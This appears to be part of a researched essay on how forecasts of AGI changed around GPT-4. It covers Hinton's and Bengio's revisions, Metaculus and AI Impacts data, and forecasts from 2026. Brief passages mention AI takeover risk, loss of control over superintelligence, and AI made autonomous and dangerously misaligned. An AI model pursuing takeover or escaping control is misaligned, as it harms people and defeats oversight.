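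GPT-4 is therefore very unlikely to have changed his mind. He could have heard about it early, since he spoke regularly with Sutskever, but he credited PaLM and his own thinking about hardware. In May he used GPT-4 to illustrate his view, telling the BBC that it knew far more than any person. GPT-4 may have made him more confident. Citing Hinton as someone converted by GPT-4 gets the order wrong, although PaLM was a large language model of the same general kind.

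### Testing the premises

The size comparison is rough. Hinton had to estimate GPT-4's size because OpenAI kept it secret. PaLM's size is public, and the brain has about 185 times as many connections as PaLM had parameters. But a biological connection changes over time and responds to chemical signals, so it may be equivalent to many parameters. If so, the brain has even more capacity than Hinton assumed, and it is more surprising that PaLM could compete with it. On the other hand, much of the brain controls movement, processes vision and keeps the body working, so counting only the connections available for general knowledge would shrink the gap. "A thousand times" is also a rough impression, because knowledge has no agreed unit.

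Language models also need far more text than people do. Someone who heard 30,000 words a day for 20 years would hear about 220 million words. PaLM trained on about 780 billion tokens, several thousand times as much language. Its knowledge might therefore come from training on more text rather than from a better way of learning. Hinton himself told the BBC that chatbots came to know so much through sharing between copies.

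In reply to this objection, Hinton told the MIT panel that researchers had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with a network that started from nothing. He said the fair comparison was with a network that, like the undergraduate, had already learned a great deal, and that such a network could also learn a new task from a few examples. Both have what he called a "very rich prior", meaning extensive earlier knowledge and expectations that make new information easier to use.

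This is a good answer to the claim that neural networks always need enormous amounts of data, but it gives less support to his view of backpropagation. When a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt, its parameters do not change, so backpropagation is not involved. Backpropagation was used earlier, during pretraining, which required a huge amount of text. The undergraduate acquired a rich prior from much less language, though with help from evolution and from years of seeing and touching things.

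Brains and language models may be good at different kinds of learning. Someone who lives to 80 has about 40,000 brain connections for every second of life, while PaLM had only about two-thirds of a parameter for each token of its training text. Backpropagation could be the better way to pack a huge amount of text into a limited number of parameters, even if the brain's method is better at learning from the limited experience of one lifetime.

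Hinton agreed that GPT-4 was worse than people at reasoning, but said it could already do simple reasoning and that he expected it to improve quickly. Pietro Perona, a Caltech professor on the MIT panel, gave an example of the gap between broad knowledge and reasoning. His students had built programs that recognized plants and animals better than any naturalist, but no machine came close to "a lousy biologist" at designing an experiment and interpreting the results.

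Hinton was right to expect quick improvement in reasoning, and the AI-written mathematical proofs of 2026 leave little doubt that current systems can reason. But those systems received further training in reasoning that PaLM did not, so their success supports his forecast of rapid progress more than his inference from how much a chatbot knew.

### Did he think scaling was enough?

Hinton came closest to the sufficiency claim when he told Time that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain and was "just not scaled up quite as big". This suggests that a digital network with as many connections as a brain would be more intelligent than a person. Time added that, at the rate companies were enlarging their models, AI systems could reach 100 trillion connections in less than five years. Hinton also said companies should not scale up further until they understood whether they could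 control the result, which implies that he expected larger models to be considerably more capable.

But he still saw a need for more than scale. He told the MIT panel that AI had yet to adopt "fast weights" from neuroscience, and needed to. Fast weights are connection strengths that change temporarily in response to recent input. They suit current chips badly because the chips are efficient when they apply the same weights to many inputs at once, and fast weights would differ for each input. Demis Hassabis, on the same panel, thought current systems also lacked planning, factual accuracy and a memory for particular events.

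In 2026 Hinton described a way for language models to improve that depends less on scale. A model could reason from its existing beliefs, reach a conclusion that contradicts one of them, and use the inconsistency as a signal for further training. He said this could make language models "hugely smarter without a lot more data" (Fortune, 2026). This differs from the scaling that the Chinchilla formula describes, which involves pretraining on ever more text. Hinton thought that digital networks could surpass people, and his view allowed for new hardware and new training methods.

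### His later forecasts

In a second interview, broadcast on 26 April 2025, Hinton said AI had developed even faster than he had expected (CBS, 2025). He now put superintelligence 4 to 19 years away, with a good chance of 10 years or less, according to PPC Land (2025), a marketing news site. He was struck by models that wrote out intermediate steps before answering. He called researchers from an older school of AI "utterly wrong" for saying that neural networks could not reason properly without formal logic.

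| Date of statement | What he expected | Time remaining | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | General-purpose AI | 20 years or less | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | AI that outstrips people | 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| April 2025 | Superintelligence | 4 to 19 years | 2029 to 2044 |

Both ends of Hinton's 2025 range were one calendar year later than before, although PPC Land called the range a significant acceleration. The more important change was that he now saw a good chance of arrival by 2035. Fortune reported the ten-year figure as a forecast of AGI, so news outlets disagreed about what he was predicting.

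In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. It was too early to judge these date ranges, since the earliest year in any of them was 2028. Hinton replied in the Guardian that his estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity was a warning about a serious risk, and that people had only "a couple of years" to adapt to the "alien beings" they were creating (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

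Hinton sounded more alarmed about timing at the Hinton Lectures, a series he hosted in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, he told the audience that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. He said that during his career he and his colleagues had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. Paul Christiano, the guest lecturer and a former OpenAI researcher, told the same audience that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

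## What did Yoshua Bengio change his mind about, and why?

Yoshua Bengio changed his mind about when human-level AI would arrive and how dangerous it might be. In 2023 he cut his forecast from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, because larger models had improved faster than he expected and he thought his own research might supply what they still lacked. He did not come to believe that scaling alone would produce human-level AI.

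Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, is a professor at the Université de Montréal and the founder of Mila, an AI institute there. According to a September 2023 Time profile, he showed in 2003 that neural networks could learn patterns in language by predicting the next word. He also helped develop attention, which lets a network give more weight to the most relevant parts of its input. Transformers, including GPT-4, depend on attention.

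### His earlier view

Bengio thought that deep learning had captured much of system 1, the fast and intuitive kind of thinking, but little of system 2, the slow and deliberate kind. He wrote in *Yoshua Bengio*, a short article for the education company DeepLearning.AI, that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap". A network needed a huge amount of practice to learn a video game that a person picks up quickly. People could select a few relevant facts, combine them into an explanation and usually tell causes from effects. Text generators only learned to predict the next word, and they were often confident when they were wrong.

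He still held this view in March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, when he and a doctoral student, Edward Hu, proposed a remedy in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*. They argued that reasoning needs a world model, which holds knowledge of how things work, and an inference machine, which finds answers that fit that knowledge. The rules of Go make up a very small world model, but playing the game like a champion takes a very large network. A world model should stay compact, because a large one can fit a limited amount of data in misleading ways. An inference machine can be as large as developers can afford, because it can practice on an unlimited supply of questions put to the world model. A language model uses one network for both jobs, and Bengio and Hu suspected that this gave it a needlessly complicated world model that failed in unfamiliar situations.

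To train the inference machine, Bengio's group had invented generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds an answer in steps and learns to produce each possible answer in proportion to its score, which here would measure how well the answer fits the world model. Suppose the question is why the grass is wet, and the possible answers are rain (score 6), a sprinkler (3) and dew (1). A program that seeks only the best answer will always choose rain. A GFlowNet might first choose between natural and human causes, picking natural ones 7 times in 10 because rain and dew have 7 of the 10 points. It would then choose rain over dew 6 times in 7. Overall, it would answer rain 60% of the time, a sprinkler 30% and dew 10%, so its answers would also show how uncertain it was.

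Bengio and Hu thought that making language models larger was unlikely to fix their factual errors and unpredictable behavior. They cited the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that had collected tasks, many involving reasoning, on which larger models did worse. But the inference machine they wanted was itself a very large network, so they were not against scale.

### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

Bengio gave the fullest account of how he changed his mind in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that when ChatGPT came out, he immediately looked for its failures, and took the incoherent answers he found as a sign that it was still far from system 2 reasoning. Within a month or two, he was increasingly impressed. To his surprise, the best systems had largely mastered language and could more or less pass the Turing test,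 in which a machine must converse by text well enough to be taken for a human. ChatGPT still made things up and contradicted itself, but in most cases it could produce "the appearance of reasoning".

When GPT-4 came out, Bengio saw clear progress on system 2 abilities. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and only used more computation, longer training, and more or better data. He was guessing, because OpenAI had kept those details secret. If he was right, scale and data had improved abilities that he had expected to require a new method.

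He had therefore begun to change his mind before GPT-4 appeared, and GPT-4 pushed him further. In a 2023 interview with David Remnick on The New Yorker Radio Hour, he said that most AI researchers had expected something like the competence of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in perhaps 10 or 20 years and human-level intelligence in perhaps 50, which implies a gap of 30 to 40 years. If ChatGPT had arrived early but the gap had stayed the same, human-level AI would still have been 30 to 40 years away. A forecast of 5 to 20 years requires a shorter gap as well. The figures are rough, but they show that ChatGPT's early arrival cannot explain the whole change in his forecast.

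Bengio gave slightly different versions of the new forecast that summer.

| Statement in 2023 | What he was forecasting | Earlier expectation | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ on his website, 24 June | AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks | 20 to 100 years | 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence |
| Senate testimony, 25 July | AI at least equal to people on most cognitive tasks | A few decades to a century | A few years to a couple of decades |
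| Essay, August | Human-level AI | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence |

Counted from 2023, his 90% interval runs from 2028 to 2043. He did not say how he split the other 10% between earlier and later dates, but even if all of it was for later dates, he was giving human-level AI at least a 90% chance of arriving by 2043. That is very confident for someone who believed that researchers had yet to discover an essential part of it.

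### Scaling and his own research

In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio wrote that language models had become competent unexpectedly fast "simply because of scale". This suggested to him that minor changes to the algorithms might close the rest of the gap within a few years. He also pointed to the billions of dollars that ChatGPT's success had attracted to AI research.

He said in the same FAQ that AI was "missing fundamental pieces" and that his concern did not depend on scaling being enough. Under his working hypothesis, minor changes could supply those pieces. Developers would keep the existing kind of neural network but train it with system 2 objectives, as an inference machine. The result would still be a large network, but it would have learned from more than observed text.

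His own work also made the missing pieces seem closer. By August 2023 he had spent more than two years on a new way of training large networks that he thought might bridge the system 2 gap. In the essay he said his old estimates needed to change radically because of this work and the progress he had seen in ChatGPT and GPT-4. His shorter timeline therefore relied on a discovery, which he would not have needed if he had thought larger versions of GPT-4 would be enough.

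His Senate testimony shows that people with similar forecasts for human-level AI can hold different beliefs about scaling. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) reported that he, Hinton and LeCun all now expected human-level AI within a few years to a couple of decades. He said Hinton thought the necessary ingredients were probably already known, while he and LeCun thought researchers had mostly worked out intuitive intelligence but still lacked parts of reasoning.

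Outsiders had little reason to put as much weight on GFlowNets as he did. The applications he and Hu listed in March 2023 included designing molecules for drugs, scheduling computations and inferring which variables cause which. These were real uses, but none involved a general reasoner that could compete with GPT-4. Researchers also tend to be optimistic about their own methods, and Bengio acknowledged in the essay that cognitive biases probably still affected his thinking. But his forecast did not depend entirely on his own group, since he knew others were working on the same shortcomings.

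### Why he signed the pause letter

Bengio signed the March 2023 open letter, which called for a step back from a "dangerous race to ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", as quoted in Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. He explained that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

Most of Bengio's reasons for signing the letter concerned what people might do with AI systems that can pass for human. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he argued that people could use these systems to spread political disinformation, and that a few companies or countries could gain too much power. He also thought that competition after ChatGPT was making companies more secretive and less careful, and that society needed time to write new rules. He had little hope that the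 letter would slow the companies down, but he wanted to start a public debate. He wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, although he thought somebody might build dangerous autonomous systems later. None of these reasons requires believing that scaling is enough to reach AGI, so his signature is not evidence that he believed it.

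Bengio had known the arguments about losing control of AI for years, and had read Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* in 2019 without changing course. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far in the future. ChatGPT made that belief hard to keep, and concern for his children also led him to change course. Because he now expected the danger sooner, he also changed his mind about whether trying to make AI more intelligent was a good use of his career.

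### The appearance of reasoning

A skeptic could object that appearing to reason is much weaker evidence than reasoning. Language models train on many written arguments, so they may learn what an argument looks like, with premises, a "therefore" and a conclusion, without learning to make the conclusion depend on the premises. Bengio's phrase is consistent with this objection, and he and Hu had made a similar criticism of language models in March 2023.

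Bengio later replied that what an AI system can achieve matters more than its inner process. He noted in his July 2024 essay, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, that people also often reason badly and contradict themselves. But his main answer was that people have to decide what to do before they know who is right. He gave the example of two physicists who disagreed in 1939 about how to treat a possible nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down a 10% possibility, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.

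The June 2023 FAQ expressed the same idea as a formula for the risk of catastrophe:

Risk = A × [1 − (1 − B) × (1 − C)] × (1 − D)

- A is the probability that within 10 years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B is the probability that someone would then deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- C is the probability that someone would instruct it in a way that made it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
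- D is the probability that existing defenses would prevent a catastrophe.

Bengio invited experts to fill in their own numbers. If B, C and D are all 50%, someone who also puts A, the chance of superhuman AI within 10 years, at 50% gets a risk of about 19%. Someone who lowers A to 10% because they think GPT-4 only imitates reasoning still gets almost 4%, far more than most people would accept from a new aircraft or drug.

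This is a good argument for precautions, but it does not support the forecast. If a 10% chance is enough to justify acting, a case for acting does not show that the chance is 90%. In a July 2024 essay, Bengio recommended humility because progress might continue at the same rate or stall and leave AGI decades away. His 2023 interval had allowed at most a 10% chance of AGI arriving after 2043.

### His later statements

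In the July 2024 essay he wrote that nobody could rule out reaching AGI with "some trick on top of current methods". He thought the breakthrough would have to combine GPT-4's knowledge and command of language with AlphaGo's ability to plan. Reasoning models appeared later that year. Bengio (2025) said in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a talk given in April, that they had broken through barriers in reasoning and programming that he had expected to stand for many more years. So he had underestimated the speed of progress again, even though he had told the Senate in 2023 that a breakthrough might be close. He had been right that something besides larger-scale pretraining would help with reasoning, but OpenAI made these advances by training language models further with reinforcement learning, without the separate world model that he and Hu had recommended.

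By then he thought the largest remaining gap was planning, especially over long tasks. He cited a study by METR, a research group that tests AI systems, which measured tasks by how long they take a person. The length of task that the best systems could complete had doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 380-fold in five years, so a one-hour limit would become more than nine working weeks. Bengio said that if the trend continued, AI would reach human-level planning in about five years, or around 2030, but he warned that the study covered only a particular family of tasks.

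In October 2025, Bengio (2025) wrote on Bluesky that the most advanced AI could reach or surpass human level "within just a few years". Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) reports that he gave a wider range in January 2026, saying that AI might perform most human tasks within five years, or that progress might slow down if the technology ran into unforeseen limits.

A month later he questioned whether a single date for AGI made sense. Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026) quotes him saying that the idea of AGI reaching human level had become meaningless, because AI systems would be extremely weak in some ways but dangerous in the wrong hands. On this view, an AI system could far outperform people at mathematics yet fail at something most people find easy, and forecasters would disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

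Meanwhile, his own research had turned to safety. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop what he calls Scientist AI, which keeps his old division between hypotheses about the world and a network that draws inferences from them. It would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, rather than predict what a person would write next. He told Wiblin that developers could reuse almost all their current techniques and data, and would mainly have to change the training objective and the format of the data. He thought the result might be more capable as well as more honest. But training a full-scale version would cost billions, and LawZero had raised only about $35 million.

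## How far did forecasts of AGI move, and when did they move?

Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for AGI nearly 17 years earlier under a lenient definition and almost 26 years earlier under a stricter one. Most of both shifts happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT. AI researchers changed their forecasts later. Their median date in summer 2022 was almost the same as in 2016, but by fall 2023 it was 13 years earlier.

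### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and users earn scores once the outcome of a question is clear. For a question about a date, each user gives a probability distribution, and the site combines these into one. News stories quote the median of the combined distribution. Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts. It takes each user's latest forecast, orders these from oldest to newest, and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast counts about 19 times as much as the fiftieth.

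The community prediction can therefore change without anyone changing their mind. In an example from the site's guide, Alex gives an event an 80% chance and Bailey gives it 60%, so the community prediction is 70%. It falls to 60% when Cedar joins with a forecast of 20%, and to 50% when Bailey withdraws.

In two well-known Metaculus questions about AGI, forecasters predict when the public will learn of a single system that meets every requirement on a list and can explain its choices. For the weaker system, the list includes passing a Turing test, interpreting ambiguous sentences, doing the math section of the SAT from images, and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The stronger system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it as a machine, answer expert-level questions in many fields, pass programming interviews, and assemble a model car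 from instructions.

### The path from 2020 to 2023

| Date of reading | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Spring 2022, before the fall | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| April 2022, after PaLM | 2036 | |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |

The medians for spring 2022 and spring 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The October 2022 values come from an article Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute.

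After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the median forecast for the weaker system fell to the early 2030s. It then rose by about 15 years, although researchers kept publishing evidence that larger models worked better. One guess at the time was that forecasters had expected OpenAI to announce GPT-4 and were disappointed. In his June 2023 article *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander wrote that forecasters had added the years back "for approximately no reason".

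The steep fall began in early 2022. DeepMind published Chinchilla at the end of March, and Google announced PaLM a few days later. In May DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. None of these became famous outside the field, but Metaculus users discussed them at length. One user, TryingToPredictFuture, argued that Google no longer needed theoretical breakthroughs and could improve its results on any language benchmark by adding more chips. This argument is close to the sufficiency claim, and it came almost a year before GPT-4's release. A second user said PaLM had only removed doubts about a scaling law that already looked plausible. Another, TemetNosce, thought the old forecasts had been badly out of line with the field and were only now catching up.

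In the spring 2023 discussion *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a reader thought a graph of the stronger question showed the medians starting to fall in December 2021, before any of these papers. Others replied that individual values varied too much to identify the month the decline began. One suggested chain-of-thought prompting, in which users ask a model to write out intermediate steps, as another possible cause.

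The same discussion shows the risk of extending such graphs. A straight line through all the forecasts for the stronger system gave an arrival date of 9 October 2025, while a line through only those made since the start of 2022 gave 31 October 2023. Both dates have passed, and the question was still open in March 2026.

### How much could ChatGPT and GPT-4 account for?

By October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the median for the weaker system had already fallen by 14 or 15 years. It fell by only two or three more years by spring 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. That is less than a fifth of the total decline. For the stronger system, the median fell by eight or nine years in the later period, about a third of the total. Alexander judged from a graph of the weaker-system forecast that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 had affected it very much.

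Counting in years, however, understates the later changes, because taking eight years off a forecast of 18 is proportionally a bigger revision than taking eight years off a forecast of 35. The expected wait for the stronger system roughly halved before ChatGPT, from about 35 years to 18 by the end of October 2022, and halved again afterward, to eight and a half by spring 2023. For the weaker system, the wait fell from about 20 years to 6 and then to less than 3, so most of the proportional change came in 2022.

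ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two readings, so comparing the readings does not separate the effects of the two releases. But at least one team of forecasters with an excellent record, Samotsvety, had already shortened its timeline before GPT-4. On 21 January 2023 it gave AGI a 31% chance of arriving by 2030, according to Hadshar. It defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% who could consult experts.

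### New forecasters and other complications

PaLM also drew new forecasters to the weaker question. In about a month around its release, the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354. If the 70 newcomers had made the 70 most recent forecasts, the e^√n rule would have given them 87% of the total weight. Regular users were revising their forecasts too, so the newcomers' actual share was smaller. Still, a modest number of enthusiasts could have moved the median by several years. By spring 2023 there were 747 forecasters, many of whom may have joined because of excitement over ChatGPT.

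New arrivals are unlikely to explain the whole fall, since some established users said in the comments that they had changed their own forecasts. Even those changes were not always direct responses to a new AI model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who had recently joined OpenAI, said he had not looked at the question for two years until April and May 2022, when he built new models of the problem and thought through more arguments. He suggested that striking news often leads people to reconsider their timelines, even when the news itself doesn't change their minds.

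Forecasts can differ more between groups of forecasters than they change in response to news. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 superforecasters, people with proven records on shorter-term questions, and 89 experts. It asked some of them about a system much like the stronger one on Metaculus, but without the robotics. When the tournament closed on 31 October, the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, while Metaculus users gave 2040 for the harder version that included robotics. One tournament team noted that the scaling hypothesis had "recently gained in popularity", which made early dates seem more credible.

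The forecasts also depended on how AGI was defined. In a follow-up survey, the superforecasters gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070 when the organizers defined it as AI that could cheaply replace all human labor, or change the world as profoundly. They evidently thought this was much harder than passing a list of tests.

Neither Metaculus list fits the usual idea of AGI well. A system could meet the weaker one and still be unable to do most jobs, while an AI that could do any office job might fail the stronger one because it could not assemble a model car. Neither list tests whether a system can work on a project for months or make an original discovery. The forecasts were also sometimes inconsistent. A participant in the 2023 discussion pointed out that Metaculus users expected a shorter gap between weak AGI and superintelligence than between weak and strong AGI, although a superintelligence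 should be able to do everything on the stronger list.

There is some evidence that Metaculus's AI forecasts are informative. Alexander cites the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who compared Metaculus's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. These were mostly short-term questions, so success on them may not extend to a forecast about 2040.

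### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has three times surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Its main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks other respondents a similar question, which is when machines will be able to take over every occupation.

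| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for every task (HLMI) | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | About 740 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Fall 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the last survey and compared it with the first two. Not every respondent received every question. The 2047 figure combines answers from 1,714 people, and the 2116 figure combines answers from 774.

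Researchers answered the 2022 survey after Chinchilla, PaLM and Gato had appeared, yet their HLMI date was only one year earlier than in 2016. Metaculus users had already cut many years from their forecasts by then. A likely reason for the difference is that Metaculus users had chosen to follow the question, whereas many of the researchers worked on narrow technical problems and had perhaps never thought carefully about AGI. Alexander noticed that the 2022 respondents did not expect AI to write simple sorting programs in Python until 2025, though he judged that it had done so in 2021. They also predicted that five abilities were four to ten years away, and ChatGPT showed all five three months later.

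Alexander suspected that people often choose a number of years that sounds reasonable. If a hard problem always sounds six years away, the predicted date moves later each time someone repeats the survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the median prediction for specific tasks moved three years later, about half the shift this habit alone would produce. The habit cannot explain the 2023 result for HLMI, because the expected wait itself shrank, from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

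The researchers changed their minds less about specific tasks. Grace and colleagues found that forecast dates for the 32 tasks in both of the last two surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and that 11 of them moved later. Most of the tasks were already expected in less than ten years, so there was less room for a large change. But the contrast suggests that respondents revised their general impression of how far AI could go more than their expectations of what it would soon be able to do.

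Some of the 2023 predictions have proved much too cautious. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a longstanding mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, within 27 years. Three years later, OpenAI's models had solved several longstanding problems.

### Why "all occupations" gives a later date than "all tasks"

In 2023 the two questions gave dates 69 years apart. This is strange, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason, but the questions differ in several ways that could matter:

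- Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about difficult cases may have made full automation seem further away.
- Only the question about tasks told them to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt scientific progress.
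- Some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Others may have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, even though the instructions asked only when it would be feasible.

The form of the question also has a large effect on the answers. The organizers asked half the respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived, and the other half for the probability that it would have arrived by certain years. The first group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The combined forecast of 2047 gives both forms equal weight, so it is not a precise expert estimate. The change since 2022 is more reliable, because the wording stayed the same and even the second group's 34 years was shorter than the previous survey's combined result.

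The change still cannot be attributed to GPT-4 specifically. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google released Bard, Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, and Anthropic released two versions of Claude. Thousands of people signed open letters about AI risk, and governments began to discuss regulation. The organizers also invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, although they found that this had no notable effect on opinion. To isolate GPT-4's effect, they would have needed to survey comparable researchers shortly before and after its release on 14 March 2023, and ideally to ask why anyone's answer had changed.

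### Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil

In November 2023, Habryka organized and summarized a written debate, *AI Timelines*, between three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject. Each estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people did entirely remotely in 2023. Kokotajlo, who still worked at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Ajeya Cotra, of the charitable foundation Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Ege Erdil, of the research group Epoch, gave 40. All three had seen GPT-4, so they disagreed about how to interpret it and what would come next.

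Cotra and Kokotajlo used the same kind of model. Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much computation it would take to train a network comparable to the human brain, and when somebody could afford it. Her median for transformative AI was then about 2052. In 2022, before ChatGPT, she moved it to 2040, partly because GPT models had impressed her more than she expected. Her estimate of 13 years in the 2023 debate implied 2036, although for a somewhat different milestone. Most of her change, too, came before GPT-4.

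Kokotajlo thought the necessary computation was smaller by a factor of about a thousand, partly because he expected developers to train AI mainly on very short predictions and add a relatively small number of long tasks as a "cherry on top". Long tasks require far more computation per example because feedback comes slowly. Someone running a company may wait months to learn whether a decision was good, while someone balancing a broom sees the effect of each movement within a second. Cotra's original model had included scenarios in which the average example represented 10,000 to a million seconds of experience.

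By 2023 Cotra had largely accepted this. She still expected slower progress because language models were poor at learning from their prompts and easy to trip up with unusual inputs. Useful products had also taken longer than she expected, with 2023 looking roughly as she had imagined 2021 would. She compared AI to self-driving cars, which had needed years of extra work after their vision systems seemed almost good enough. Kokotajlo admitted underestimating such practical difficulties but thought they would delay AGI by only a few years.

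They also disagreed about whether AI would reach the milestone before scaling became harder. AI companies could increase computation quickly for a few years by buying more of the chips already being made, but after that the whole semiconductor industry would have to grow. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably reach the milestone before then, while Cotra thought it would more likely do so afterward.

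Erdil gave a 50% chance that a computation-based model, as extended by the researcher Tom Davidson, had captured most of what mattered. If so, he said, he would roughly agree with Cotra. If not, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a long wait. Together, these views can produce a median of 40 years. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of AGI within 40 years is 80% if the model is right and 20% if it is wrong. Weighting the two cases equally gives an overall chance of 50%. Erdil's timeline therefore depended heavily on whether something like the sufficiency claim was true.

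He also doubted that AI would soon become good at transfer, which means using what it has learned in one area to learn quickly in another. For example, a system trained on one genre of video game would pick up a different genre as fast as a person. Cotra did not expect transfer to improve much either, but thought developers could train AI directly to do AI research, which might then speed up everything else. All three said that much better transfer would shorten their timelines.

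### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than 20 years, and so do the things they are about.

| Forecaster and date | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, March 2026 | The stronger system described above | Median of September 2032 |
| LEAP panel, April–May 2026 | AI that beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | Median of 2050 |
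| State of AI Report, October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

In March 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 11 months later than in spring 2023. The date had hardly changed since GPT-4's release, despite three years of rapid progress that included the arrival of reasoning models. The expected wait fell from eight and a half years to six and a half, mostly because time had passed.

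LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasts AGI for 2050. Lee (2026) reports this in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean analysis of whether anyone will be able to score such predictions. Lee objects that the investor Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report forecasts AGI for 2027 without defining it, which makes it hard to say next year whether he was right. LEAP's forecast has a clear definition, but there is reason to suspect that 2050 is too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored several groups against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

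The most dramatic recent change came from the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo now works. His dates had moved in both directions since 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported in April 2025 that his median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, had slipped from 2027 to 2028. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his date for a different milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only slight changes in August.

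METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

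They estimated what this implied in several ways. Simply extending recent trends gave an arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. They all now think one will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given even odds of one arriving before 2029.

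This forecast has a different basis from those of 2022 and 2023. Metaculus users had inferred from PaLM's abilities that larger models would do more, while Lifland and colleagues relied on an estimate of how fast AI was already accelerating research at one company. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, and they could not confidently explain why their earlier model had failed.

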